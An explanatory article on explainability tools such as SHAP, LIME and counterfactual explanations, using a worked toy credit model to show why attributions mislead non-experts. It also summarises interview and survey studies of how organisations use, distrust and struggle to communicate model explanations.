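# Why explainability tools are hard to use outside machine learning teams, and why practitioners distrust their results

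## What explainability tools report and who has to read it

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people. Much of its practical work consists of explainability tools, which take a trained model and one of its predictions and return an account of how the model arrived at it. Lenders use them on refused applications, hospitals on risk scores, and payment companies on transactions that a model has flagged as fraud. The aim is older than the current methods. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had a substantial explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known tools today, date from 2016 and 2017.

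Both came out of machine learning research and print scores that a practitioner (someone who builds, tests or maintains models for a living) can recognize immediately. Managers, clinicians, fraud analysts, regulators and customers often have to act on the same scores, or live with decisions based on them, without having built a model. Many of these non-ML stakeholders cannot use what the tools print. Practitioners can more or less use the output, but they often disregard results that look wrong.

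### Why some models need a separate explanation

A feature is one input to a model, such as income, age or the number of payments missed in the past year. The model combines the features of a case into an output, such as the risk that a borrower will default. A linear regression multiplies each feature's value by that feature's coefficient and adds up the products. An analyst can print the coefficients as a table and read each line by itself. If the coefficient on missed payments is 10, each missed payment adds 10 points to a borrower's predicted risk, whatever their other features.

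A boosted-tree model has no table of coefficients like a regression's. Its training procedure builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors, and the model adds up their outputs. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no splits, so the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. With several hundred trees, the same feature appears in many splits, at different thresholds and combined with different features. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, and none of its weights measures a single feature's effect as a regression coefficient does. Its internal state can consist of millions of interconnected variables (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*). Each of these models is still a definite formula that a computer can evaluate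 almost instantly, but the formula is too long for a person to hold in mind.

When the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, statisticians call it an interaction, and a toy model with two features is enough to show the trouble it causes. Let the risk of default, in percentage points, be

5 + 10A + 4B + 8AB

where A is 1 for an applicant who has missed a payment and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 for an applicant with a high card balance and 0 otherwise. An applicant with neither has a risk of 5. A missed payment alone makes it 15, a high balance alone makes it 9, and the two together make it 27, because the last term adds 8 points that fall only on people with both. How much of the 27 comes from the missed payment? Starting from a clean record, it adds 10. For someone who already has a high balance, it adds 18.

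### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex model needs a second, simpler model to approximate it. An explanation produced this way, by a separate method after training, is called post hoc. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for how much it moved one prediction up or down.

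Their tool, SHAP, divides the gap between a prediction and a reference value among the features, using a rule from 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game. The share of a feature *i* is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, and *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*. The quantity *v(S)* is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from the reference group, the cases against which SHAP compares the applicant. The square bracket is the marginal contribution of *i*, which is how far the prediction moves when *i* joins the group. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The whole formula gives the average change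 in the prediction when *i* is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* describes this as features entering a room in random order, with each credited for the change in the prediction when it enters.

With two features there are only two orders, so the sum fits on a few lines. We can compare the applicant who has both problems with someone who has neither.

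| Order of arrival | Missed payment adds | High balance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 27 − 15 = 12 |
| High balance first | 27 − 9 = 18 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 14 | 8 |

The two values add up to 22, the gap between 27 and 5. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only one attribution of this additive type has it along with two other properties: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. That theorem is a large part of SHAP's appeal. Exact values take a lot of computation, however, because the number of groups doubles with every feature, and 20 features already make more than a million. SHAP therefore relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Its values also depend on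 the reference group and, where features are correlated, on how the analyst fills in the absent ones, a choice that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats as often the most consequential in the procedure.

The applicant might read "missed payment: 14" and conclude that her risk would have been 13 without the missed payment. It would have been 9, because removing the missed payment lowers her risk by 18. Removing the high balance lowers it by 12, although its attribution is 8. The 14 is the average effect of adding a missed payment to a clean record and to a record that already has a high balance, and only the second matches hers. So an attribution is not a slope or a reliable prediction of what a change would achieve.

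In larger models, readers can get the direction of an effect wrong as well as its size. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. The doctor looks at a standard SHAP plot, in which the values for age rise as patients get older, and naturally infers that this patient's predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. But for one patient in the paper's examples, the prediction falls as age increases with everything else fixed. The plot shows only the share credited to age, while the shares credited to other features, such as chest pain on exertion, can also change with age. The doctor's inference is safe in additive models, where features don't interact, but few boosted trees or neural networks are additive.

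In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues considered all attribution methods that share two properties with SHAP: the scores add up to the gap from the baseline, and in a model without interactions each feature's score is what it would be if that feature stood alone. They proved that, for model classes about as rich as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only these scores cannot in general do better than random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output. This is a worst-case result about methods of inference that must work for every model in the class, so a given SHAP value on a given model may well indicate the right direction. But one cannot tell from the scores alone when it does, and they also found failures on eight standard datasets. To find out what would happen after a change, they recommend changing the input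 and running the model again.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a year before SHAP, gets to a list of scores by another route. It makes many altered copies of the case, each with some of its components switched off, and runs the complex model on every copy. It then gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original and fits a small linear model to the weighted results, with a cap on the number of features. The coefficients of that small model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

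$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where the first term measures how badly *g* imitates the complex model *f* near the case *x*, the function π<sub>x</sub> says what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity. In the authors' illustration a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. A doctor can hold that list up against what she knows.

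The loan model shows how the definition of "near" affects LIME's scores. Only four versions of an applicant exist, so an analyst can fit the line to all of them. If she gives the original applicant full weight, the two versions with one change half weight, and the version with both changes a quarter, the best-fitting line is about 1.4 + 15.3A + 9.3B. The missed payment's score of 15.3 lies between its Shapley value of 14 and the true effect of removing it, 18, and moves closer to 18 as the analyst gives the distant versions less weight. LIME's scores are not guaranteed to add up to the model's prediction, and here the line gives a risk of 26.1 when the model gives 27. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if a model curves sharply even close to the case, there may be no straight line that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. LIME uses only a handful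 of features, which is why Molnar thinks it might suit lay readers better than a full set of Shapley values.

### Counterfactual explanations and readable models

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, without giving any scores. For example, a lender might refuse an applicant earning £30,000 and add that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. Wachter and colleagues, who give this example, want such statements to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, none of which requires explaining how the model works internally. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though several alternatives may be more useful than one. If the lender in the toy example refuses anyone with a risk above 20, the applicant would have been accepted with either no missed payment (risk 9) or a low card balance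 (risk 15). She cannot undo a missed payment but can pay down a card, so the card balance is the feature that matters to her, even though its Shapley value is smaller. Counterfactuals can also be misread. Günther and colleagues describe an applicant who learns that she needs $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000 and takes two years to save it. She assumes that the advice still holds now that she is two years older and that $15,000 would also be enough, but neither is guaranteed if the model is complicated enough.

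The other option is to replace the black box with a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree, a list of rules or a regression with few terms. In the toy model, for example, a reader can see everything from the four numbers, including the interaction that the two Shapley values don't show separately. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build such models from the start for serious decisions, because explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice and can do great harm. How much accuracy is lost depends on the data. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, write that readable models can match opaque ones in many settings, especially with well-structured data and meaningful features, yet organisations often pick the opaque model because it does better on their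 dataset, takes less manual work or comes ready-made. Even a model of a readable type can be hard to follow. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that anyone can follow a linear model in which hundreds of features matter, even when the weights are listed.

### Who reads the output

Liao and Varshney sort the people who want explanations into five groups. Each comes to the refused loan with a different question.

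| Reader | Question | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Is the model relying on something it should not? | Attributions across many cases, tests on altered inputs |
| Business owner | Is this model good enough, and lawful enough, to use on our customers? | An overview of its logic, error rates, known limits |
| Front-line user, such as a loan officer | Should I go along with this score for this person? | The main reasons in this case, and how often the model errs on similar ones |
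| Regulator | Does the lender treat applicants lawfully, and can it show that? | Records of data, testing and outcomes by group |
| Person affected | Why was it no, and what would make it yes? | A counterfactual, and grounds for contesting the decision |

Feature attributions help most in the first row and partly in the third. This roughly fits their origins, since researchers developed many of these algorithms without a particular use in mind, or mainly to help people inspect models. Liao and collaborators interviewed 20 designers about 16 machine learning applications and collected more than 50 questions that users ask, which they grouped into nine categories. An attribution addresses one category, "why this prediction?" The others include why the model didn't make a different prediction, what would happen if an input changed, how to get a different result, how well the system performs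 and what data it learned from. One person may also ask different questions at different times. For example, a doctor wants an overview of a risk model when first introduced to it and the reasons for one patient's score later on.

The mismatch is greatest when engineers hand their results to decision-makers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a clear rationale. The decision-makers want to know why one variable outranks another, what would happen after a feasible intervention, and whether they can trust the data in all conditions, none of which the list shows.

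### Faithful, plausible, intelligible

People call an explanation good for at least three reasons. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does. It is plausible if it fits what the reader already believes, whether or not it is faithful. It is intelligible if its intended reader can understand it correctly and use it for their task.

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant with the risk of 27, "We declined your application because of your weak employment-stability profile." She has changed jobs twice in a year, so she finds this plausible and does not appeal. But the explanation is not faithful, because employment is not one of the model's two inputs. Martens and colleagues give almost the same sentence as an example of an unfaithful explanation. The letter is also not intelligible, because she cannot tell what a strong profile would be or how long she would need to stay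 in a job to have one. If the lender sent her the SHAP output instead (base value 5, missed payment +14, high balance +8), the explanation would be far more faithful. But she would probably take the 14 to be how much lower her risk would have been without the missed payment, so it would not be intelligible to her. If she were sure that she had never missed a payment, she would not find it plausible either.

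Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the first two qualities is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that looks convincing but does not reflect the model's reasoning. They also warn against judging faithfulness by whether people do better with the explanation than without it. A tool could highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the meaningful words, and their decisions would improve, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Asking people whether an explanation seems right does not help either, since someone who already knew how the model reasons would not need one. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because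 any simplification loses something. The 14 and 8 are a fair example, since they add up perfectly but nobody could recover the 18 from them. How to measure the degree is still unsolved. Researchers use several indirect tests, whose results can differ between tasks or models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

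In practice, people mostly check whether explanations are plausible. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved an explainability method. Twenty-four had used feature attribution. Fifteen had judged the explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, and eight had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it. Four had run a user study, the only one of these methods that could show whether the intended readers understood the explanations. The sample is small and may overrepresent people who like these tools; 26 of the 34 had found them at least moderately helpful. Even so, the two most common complaints, each named by 15 respondents, were difficulty explaining results to end users and not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

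## Thirty organisations where explanations stayed with the engineers

By 2020 researchers had published many methods for explaining models, but few had studied how companies used them. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. Organisations that used explanations mostly showed them to the machine learning engineers who built the models, to help them find faults. The people affected by the models' outputs rarely saw the explanations.

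Fiddler Labs, a start-up that sells explainability software, ran one set of interviews with around 20 data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use such software. The data scientists hoped that explanations would help them debug poor predictions, notice when incoming data had drifted from the training data, and get models through internal audits. They also wanted explanations for customers. One company wanted to explain its underwriting decisions, and another needed to respond to complaints. People may be inclined to tell a vendor that its kind of product would help, so these answers are better evidence of what data scientists wanted than of what they would have used.

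The other set covered about 30 people at about 20 organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice for AI. Roughly a third were executives, half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies. Feature attribution was by far the most common method among them, usually in the form of Shapley values. Nobody reported deploying a method that explains a whole model instead of a single prediction. Bhatt and colleagues list eight of the uses they found:

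| Industry | Purpose of the model | Explanation | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Insurance | Risk assessment | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Content moderation | Malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Finance | Cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Facial recognition | Smile detection | Feature attribution | Engineers |
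| Content moderation | Sentiment of posts | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers |
| Healthcare | Access to Medicare | Counterfactual | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Objects in images | Smallest change that fools the model | Quality-assurance engineers |

Three of the eight uses of explanations in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* reached professionals outside engineering, so the description of consumers in the conference slides as "almost exclusively ML engineers" is a little too strong. In those three uses, the organisations compared explanation methods by completeness, another name for the local accuracy that exact Shapley values always have. Local accuracy has no bearing on whether a loan officer understands the scores. None of the eight uses reached a borrower or a patient.

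One organisation, which Bhatt and colleagues call Organisation A, helps financial institutions explain their credit models. Before launch, risk analysts review the Shapley values to check that the model relies on the features a person would use. Loan officers can also see the values, and customer support staff can turn them into percentages and tell an applicant, for instance, that age decided 55% of the outcome. Applicants don't receive the explanation itself, although Organisation A hopes to show it to them eventually.

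Percentages like these have the same problem as the scores they are calculated from. In the toy loan model, the missed payment scored 14 and the high balance 8, so the applicant would hear that the missed payment decided 64% of the outcome, but not that paying down her card would have got her the loan.

Engineers did find explanations useful. Organisation B builds software that reads drivers' facial expressions from video. Its engineers use heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the model most, and found that a detector for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth. People tend to raise their cheeks when they smile, so the model had picked up the wrong cue. An engineer who sees this can change the data or the design. Organisation B now trains a separate model for each sign of drowsiness, such as closed eyes or a yawn, and uses a simple model to combine their outputs. The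 method still had limits, because nobody could look through heatmaps for 100 million frames and averaging them produced nothing meaningful.

### Why the explanations went no further

Many organisations had never decided what their explanations were for. One research scientist said that senior managers pushed hard for explainability, and Bhatt and colleagues add that it sometimes became a box to tick. An engineer looking for a bug doesn't need a stated purpose, because she knows what she is looking for. A team writing to customers has to decide whether the explanation should justify the decision, help the customer change it or invite a correction, because each purpose requires different content.

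Organisations also treated the judgement of domain experts as the right answer. When an explanation disagreed with the experts, some organisations had a person vet it before any user saw it. Part of the disagreement came from spurious correlations, which are patterns in the data with no cause behind them. A strange explanation is useful to an engineer because it may expose a fault in the model, but a company that sends it to a customer has given a written reason that it cannot defend. However, the experts judge whether an explanation is plausible, and a faithful explanation of a badly trained model ought to seem implausible to them.

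Organisation F, an insurer, did try to explain its prices to customers by showing them how it had priced similar drivers. To find those drivers, it used influence functions, a technique that estimates which training cases most affected a prediction. The calculation was too slow for live use, and many of the cases it returned were outliers, drivers so unusual that they influenced everyone's prediction. A customer asking about her premium might have been shown a driver whose record was nothing like hers.

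Three organisations raised concerns about privacy. Someone who collects enough explanations may be able to work out how a model behaves or learn something about the people in its training data, and explanations based on influence functions reveal actual training cases.

The fear of misleading people came up more plainly at a workshop that the Partnership on AI held for 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers from five countries. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, report one participant's worry that nobody can know whether a post hoc explanation reflects what happens inside the model. They add that other researchers had already manipulated attribution methods to fool users or hide a model's unfairness. If these worries are justified, a company that keeps its SHAP scores internal may be acting responsibly.

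Participants also worried about how people would use accurate explanations. If a landlord's screening tool told rejected tenants why it turned them down, brokers and experienced applicants would adjust their next application, while people with less know-how would go on being rejected. In a medical example, a model attributes much of a patient's risk to weight. The patient loses weight but still has the high blood pressure that went with it, and if blood pressure is not among the model's features, the model now underestimates the risk. One such patient would hardly affect the model's accuracy, but accuracy would fall if doctors turned the explanation into a standard treatment plan. For the tenants, participants suggested counterfactual explanations about things that matter to the decision, possibly with simpler models underneath.

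### Builders, breakers and consumers

Explanations have to pass between people in different roles. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) describes three, based on 22 interviews at 20 companies. Builders design, train and install the model. Breakers, who include doctors, business analysts, product managers and auditors, know the subject well enough to say where the model goes wrong, but may know little about machine learning. Consumers act on the output, like a bank representative handling a loan request. One person can have more than one role.

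Hong and colleagues show how features become unreadable, a problem Bhatt and colleagues do not list among their reasons. Builders add, drop, rescale and combine columns of data to make a model more accurate, and after several of these steps a column may mean nothing to anyone else. Interviewees in finance therefore brought in business analysts before building a model. One of them went through the data dictionary with the client and asked which variables the client would expect to matter. Some builders also write a "model white paper" with auditors, which explains what each feature means and why using it carries no legal risk. After training, it is mostly too late to make the features understandable, because an explanation tool can only score the features it receives.

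A ranking of the features that moved a score is not enough, even when the features are readable. A senior data scientist in healthcare said that giving doctors the ten highest-ranked features out of 200 "just doesn't help at all". The doctors named five things they always look at, and the team needed several discussions to settle on a set of features that doctors could act on. In banking, sales representatives were often more curious about a refusal than the customers were, because they wanted to know how to turn it into an acceptance. Several builders spoke of a "curse of knowledge", meaning that they struggled to tell what other people didn't know and, when they could tell, to explain it.

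A physician who builds mortality models at first hesitated to show explanations to colleagues, fearing they would mistake a listed symptom for a cause. He changed his mind because clinicians know that lowering a patient's heart rate does not cure the disease. Borrowers have no such training, so a refused applicant could reasonably see the top feature as the thing to fix.

Some model builders also doubted the tools. One principal data scientist found that LIME's results varied widely between runs, depending on the random seed and the features. He said SHAP was consistent but would not call it good enough. A head of machine learning avoided scores and instead had her team build constraints into a model so that, for example, a better grade average could never count against an applicant. The team told users about these constraints, and users could judge whether they matched their own sense of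 fairness without learning how the model worked.

Seventeen of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine learning engineers, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not interview people in every role they describe. The study's accounts of puzzled doctors and frustrated loan staff therefore come mostly from the people who build the models, who can report that an explanation failed but may be wrong about why.

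### What had changed by 2026

None of the later studies went back to the organisations in the 2020 study, so any comparison over time is loose, but the complaints are similar. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Ten named communication with non-technical stakeholders as a challenge, making it the most common one, and seven named the lack of standard approaches. Data scientists used LIME and Shapley values for technical and legal readers but had no standard method for end users. One built custom dashboards for different audiences. An AI safety expert in the car industry thought a model's inner workings would overwhelm users and preferred to give them understandable measures of performance and robustness.

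The purpose of explanations also remained unsettled. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) reports early findings from a study with Daimler Truck in which eight practitioners applied requirements engineering (working out what a system must do before building it) to explainability. It describes the support practitioners get for this as limited.

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 experts who work on models that process text, nine or ten of them from industry (the paper gives both figures). Eight had used SHAP and seven LIME, but the experts found these methods infeasible for the largest language models because they need so many runs of the model. Eleven of the 15 said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. Some of their reasons would have been familiar in 2020. For example, an explanation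 that made sense to the expert could be unclear to a client or project partner. Conversely, an engineer who had to interpret explanations of a model's decisions on medical texts lacked the medical knowledge to understand them. Industry experts also worried about the EU's AI Act because they were unsure what it required of them.

Eleven of the 15 experts were dissatisfied, but interviews on this scale cannot show how common dissatisfaction is. Even if Dhaini and colleagues had chosen their experts at random, the result would fit a true share anywhere from about 48% to 89%. The sample was also not random. They contacted 94 people, and those who agreed to talk may have had more complaints, or more enthusiasm for the subject, than those who did not. Dhaini and colleagues ask readers to treat their percentages with caution.

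Small samples are much better for finding out what kinds of problem exist and how one leads to another. A questionnaire would probably have missed the insurer's outliers. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), which is based on 20 interviews, cites research finding that new themes often stop appearing after 9 to 17. Dhaini and colleagues also report that nothing new came up in their last interviews. But this holds only for the kind of person interviewed, so interviewing another 20 data scientists would not have shown what a loan officer sees in a SHAP plot.

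Moshkovitz and colleagues used a questionnaire, so all 34 respondents were asked the same questions. Their most common complaints were that they could not check an explanation's quality or communicate results to end users, and their reasons for choosing a method help explain this. Ease of implementation or good documentation was cited by 52.9%, popularity by 47.1%, and rigorous research behind the method by only 29.4% (respondents could choose several answers). The talk on the 2020 interviews had already attributed SHAP's popularity to convenience. Convenience is a sensible reason for an engineer who wants a quick check, but it has little to do with whether a customer will understand the result.

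Researchers seldom test explainability methods with human users. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% claimed a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%. In smaller samples from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference in 2025, 19% to 20% of papers claimed a user study.

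*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. It found human studies in 128 (0.7%) of 18,254 papers containing keywords about explainability or interpretability. Many of those papers may only mention the keywords, and Suh and colleagues looked for human studies only among the 253 papers with terms that suggested one, so they will have missed some. For research that is mainly about explainability, 11% is the better estimate, and it is still low for a field that promises to make models understandable to people.

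The respondents to the questionnaire were nonetheless fairly happy with their tools. Of the 34, 26 said explanations had helped at least moderately, including 15 who called the help significant, and only one said they had not helped at all. This seems to conflict with the dissatisfaction of 11 of the 15 experts, but the two groups were asked different questions, and a method can help a project a good deal without doing everything its user wanted. The groups also differed in makeup. Of the 34 respondents, 24 worked in academia and only six in industry, and just over half had used explanations for debugging, the purpose they served best in 2020. The sample may favour people who like these tools, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they have misunderstood, as data scientists in an earlier study were.

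The clearest sign of change since 2020 is the respondents' intended audience. Half meant their explanations for domain experts outside machine learning, and 29.4% for non-experts. These are only intentions, and because so many respondents were academics, some of the projects may never have been used outside a university. Nine other people who answered the questionnaire had used only models that can be read directly, with no post hoc tool, and three of them also had trouble explaining their results to end users.

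## A bank whose business team could not read the SHAP plots

In interview studies, people often complain that their business colleagues do not understand model explanations. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* describes one case in more detail. The paper draws on interviews conducted between April and November 2025 with 20 people, mostly in Europe, who had worked with AI systems in finance for at least six months. One of them, P6, was a developer and technical project manager at a bank. His team had built a credit model in Asia that selected customers for pre-approval. Besides financial history, the model used data on everyday behaviour, such as logins to the bank's app, cash machine use and card payments in shops.

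P6 showed the business team SHAP plots of the model, but the team could not understand them. "They were so used to the regression coefficients," he said. Having a personal loan but no credit card was also a negative predictor, the opposite of what a banker would expect. This can happen when a feature stands in for a variable the model does not include.

P6 then made what the researchers call a "translation layer". He read the plots himself and sorted what they showed into three categories that the business team already thought in: linear, inverse and complex. The researchers do not define these words, but presumably more of a linear feature raises the score, more of an inverse feature lowers it, and a complex feature can do either, depending on its level or on the rest of the customer's record. The researchers reconstructed their figure of the model from the interview. They took the features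 and directions from P6 but made up the sizes of the effects for illustration, so the figure does not show how strongly the loan feature counted.

After the launch, the bank's credit card base grew by 40% and brought in about $5 million in transactions. These figures come from P6 alone, with no time period and no estimate of what a regression would have achieved. They suggest the model was worth having, but are not evidence that the business team understood it.

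The pressure to explain the model probably came from inside the bank. Two interviewees said eurozone supervisors do not allow black-box models in decision-making, whereas one at an AI vendor described an Asian regulatory regime so weak that regulators do not ask how a model works.

### What a coefficient offers

A regression coefficient holds for every customer, whereas a SHAP value belongs to one feature of one customer. The toy loan model, in which the risk of default is 5 + 10A + 4B + 8AB, shows the difference. These are the SHAP values for all four possible applicants, compared with someone who has neither problem:

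| Applicant | Predicted risk | SHAP value of missed payment | SHAP value of high balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payment only | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| High balance only | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 27 | 14 | 8 |

A missed payment scores 10 for one applicant and 14 for another. Without the 8AB term, the model would be an ordinary regression, and an analyst could report 10 as the score for every missed payment. Unlike regression coefficients, SHAP values also depend on the reference group. If the analyst compares the applicant who has both problems with someone who already has a high balance, the missed payment scores 18 and the high balance scores 0, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

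A bank with 1,000 customers and 20 features per customer has 20,000 SHAP values, and the usual summary plot draws a dot for each one. The dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the customer's value for that feature is high or low. To find the direction of a feature's effect, a reader has to check which side the dots of each colour are on, and the plot doesn't show the size of the effect in any single place.

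Coefficients need some interpretation as well. Credit scoring has traditionally relied on logistic regression, in which a coefficient changes the odds of default by a fixed factor. A coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, which raises one borrower's risk from 5% to about 9.5% and another's from 30% to about 46%. But the odds double for both borrowers, so a bank can turn the coefficient into points on a scorecard, which its staff only have to learn to read once.

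Experimental evidence also supports using explanations that cover the whole model. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared Shapley values and counterfactuals with transparent explanations, which show how the algorithm works overall. Transparent explanations and Shapley values both improved people's understanding of the decision, but people given transparent explanations were much better at generalising from them, both in their own opinion and on a test. People given Shapley values wrongly believed they knew what to change to get a different outcome.

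P6's three categories restore some of the information the business team had from the coefficients. "Linear" and "inverse" give the direction of a feature's effect for all customers, but not its size. For a complex feature, the team learns only that there is no simple rule, and such features are a large part of why a black-box model can beat a regression. The categories can also mislead in the same way as the plots. In the heart-disease example from Günther and colleagues, the SHAP values for age rose with age while one patient's predicted risk fell. A customer could likewise be an exception to the pattern for a feature that P6 had labelled linear.

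### Why accuracy came first

The researchers asked each interviewee to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain the order. They ran no statistics on the rankings because the sample was small and they mainly wanted to hear the reasons.

Interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system must meet before anyone considers using it. If the model is wrong, an explanation doesn't help, and if the explanation is wrong too, in one project manager's words, "it's just a double issue". A bank cannot launch a system that its auditors or regulators reject, so some interviewees took compliance for granted and ranked it low. Explainability is partly a matter of compliance, but an explanation that satisfies an auditor may not mean much to a sales team.

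Once a bank had an accurate and permitted system, its staff's decision to use it depended mainly on how easy it was to understand. P6 said that if he could not communicate what he was doing, "no one will consume it". Some interviewees would give up a little accuracy for a model they could explain. Different people also need different amounts of explanation. One interviewee, who certifies AI systems, said a customer might hear only "no, because your balance is too low", while an auditor tracing the same decision backwards needs more technical detail at each step.

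These are people's own accounts of their work, and the researchers warn that interviews may miss failures such as abandoned projects. P6 and another interviewee, P10, found that SHAP was not intuitive enough for users, but the researchers also cite contrary evidence from a 2025 experiment, which found that SHAP increased finance managers' trust. They do not describe the experiment or give its sample size. The two findings may not conflict, because a manager can trust a system more after seeing a chart she cannot read.

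In *Extending application of explainable artificial intelligence for managers in financial organizations*, Sabharwal, Miah and colleagues (2024) argue that SHAP will help managers understand and trust models that detect unusual transactions, but they did not test this on any managers. They trained models on about 6.4 million synthetic transactions and 8,963 real ones. In a SHAP plot for the real data, they point out a notable interaction between two columns, "trans_ref" and "description", which would tell a manager little about why the system flagged a payment.

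### Having a language model write the translation

P6 did his translation by hand. P10 mentioned using large language models to make Shapley values "more humanly understandable". In the usual pipeline, a program computes the SHAP values for a prediction and puts them into a prompt, along with readable feature names, the features' units, the model's purpose and the intended reader. A language model then turns the prompt into a few paragraphs. In some systems, a second model compares the text with the SHAP values and sends it back if they don't match.

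In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) built a software package that does this without the final check. Developers can supply feature names, descriptions and background, and choose the language and whether the text is for a general or an expert reader. They tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. Each text took about 15 seconds and cost about 1.7 cents, so explaining 100,000 decisions would cost around $1,700.

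*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, August 2026) describes a more elaborate system that produces separate texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists about predictions of diabetes or stroke. One language model plans the text, another writes it, and a third reviews it and can trigger up to two revisions. All three use the same fixed record of the prediction and its SHAP values.

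In July 2026, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues applied the idea to machines that crush ore between two rolls (*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*). An optimisation program recommends a pressure and a speed, SHAP divides the change from a baseline setting among its causes, and a language model explains the result to the operator. The baseline is a specific setting of the same machine, which is easier to picture than an average over thousands of customers.

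| System | Who judged the text | What they gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwiyanti and colleagues | 5 laypeople, 2 doctors | Ratings from 1 to 5 of how understandable the explanation was | Laypeople: 1.55 for the plot alone, 2.64 with generic text, 3.28 with tailored text. Doctors: 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2 |
| Musicco and colleagues | 5 laypeople as patients, 5 clinicians, 5 data scientists | Ratings from 1 to 5 on five questions, for six texts each | Understandability: 4.2, 4.7 and 3.9. Trust: 3.0, 4.1 and 3.3 |
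| Darm and colleagues | 2 process engineers, 1 specialist in the machine | Informal comments | Helpful and accurate overall, but too much detail before the recommendation |

All 25 judges gave opinions. None had to answer a factual question about the model or use the text to make a decision, so these studies measure whether people felt they understood.

Only Dwiyanti and colleagues had people compare the text with a bare SHAP plot. The laypeople's average rating doubled to 3.28, which is only just above the middle of the scale. Their confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 to 3.8, while their rating of how much the explanation had helped them understand it rose from 1.8 to 3.2. With five people, the difference between these increases may be chance, but a text that raises confidence more than understanding would be bad for a patient. The doctors could already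 read the plots and preferred short explanations.

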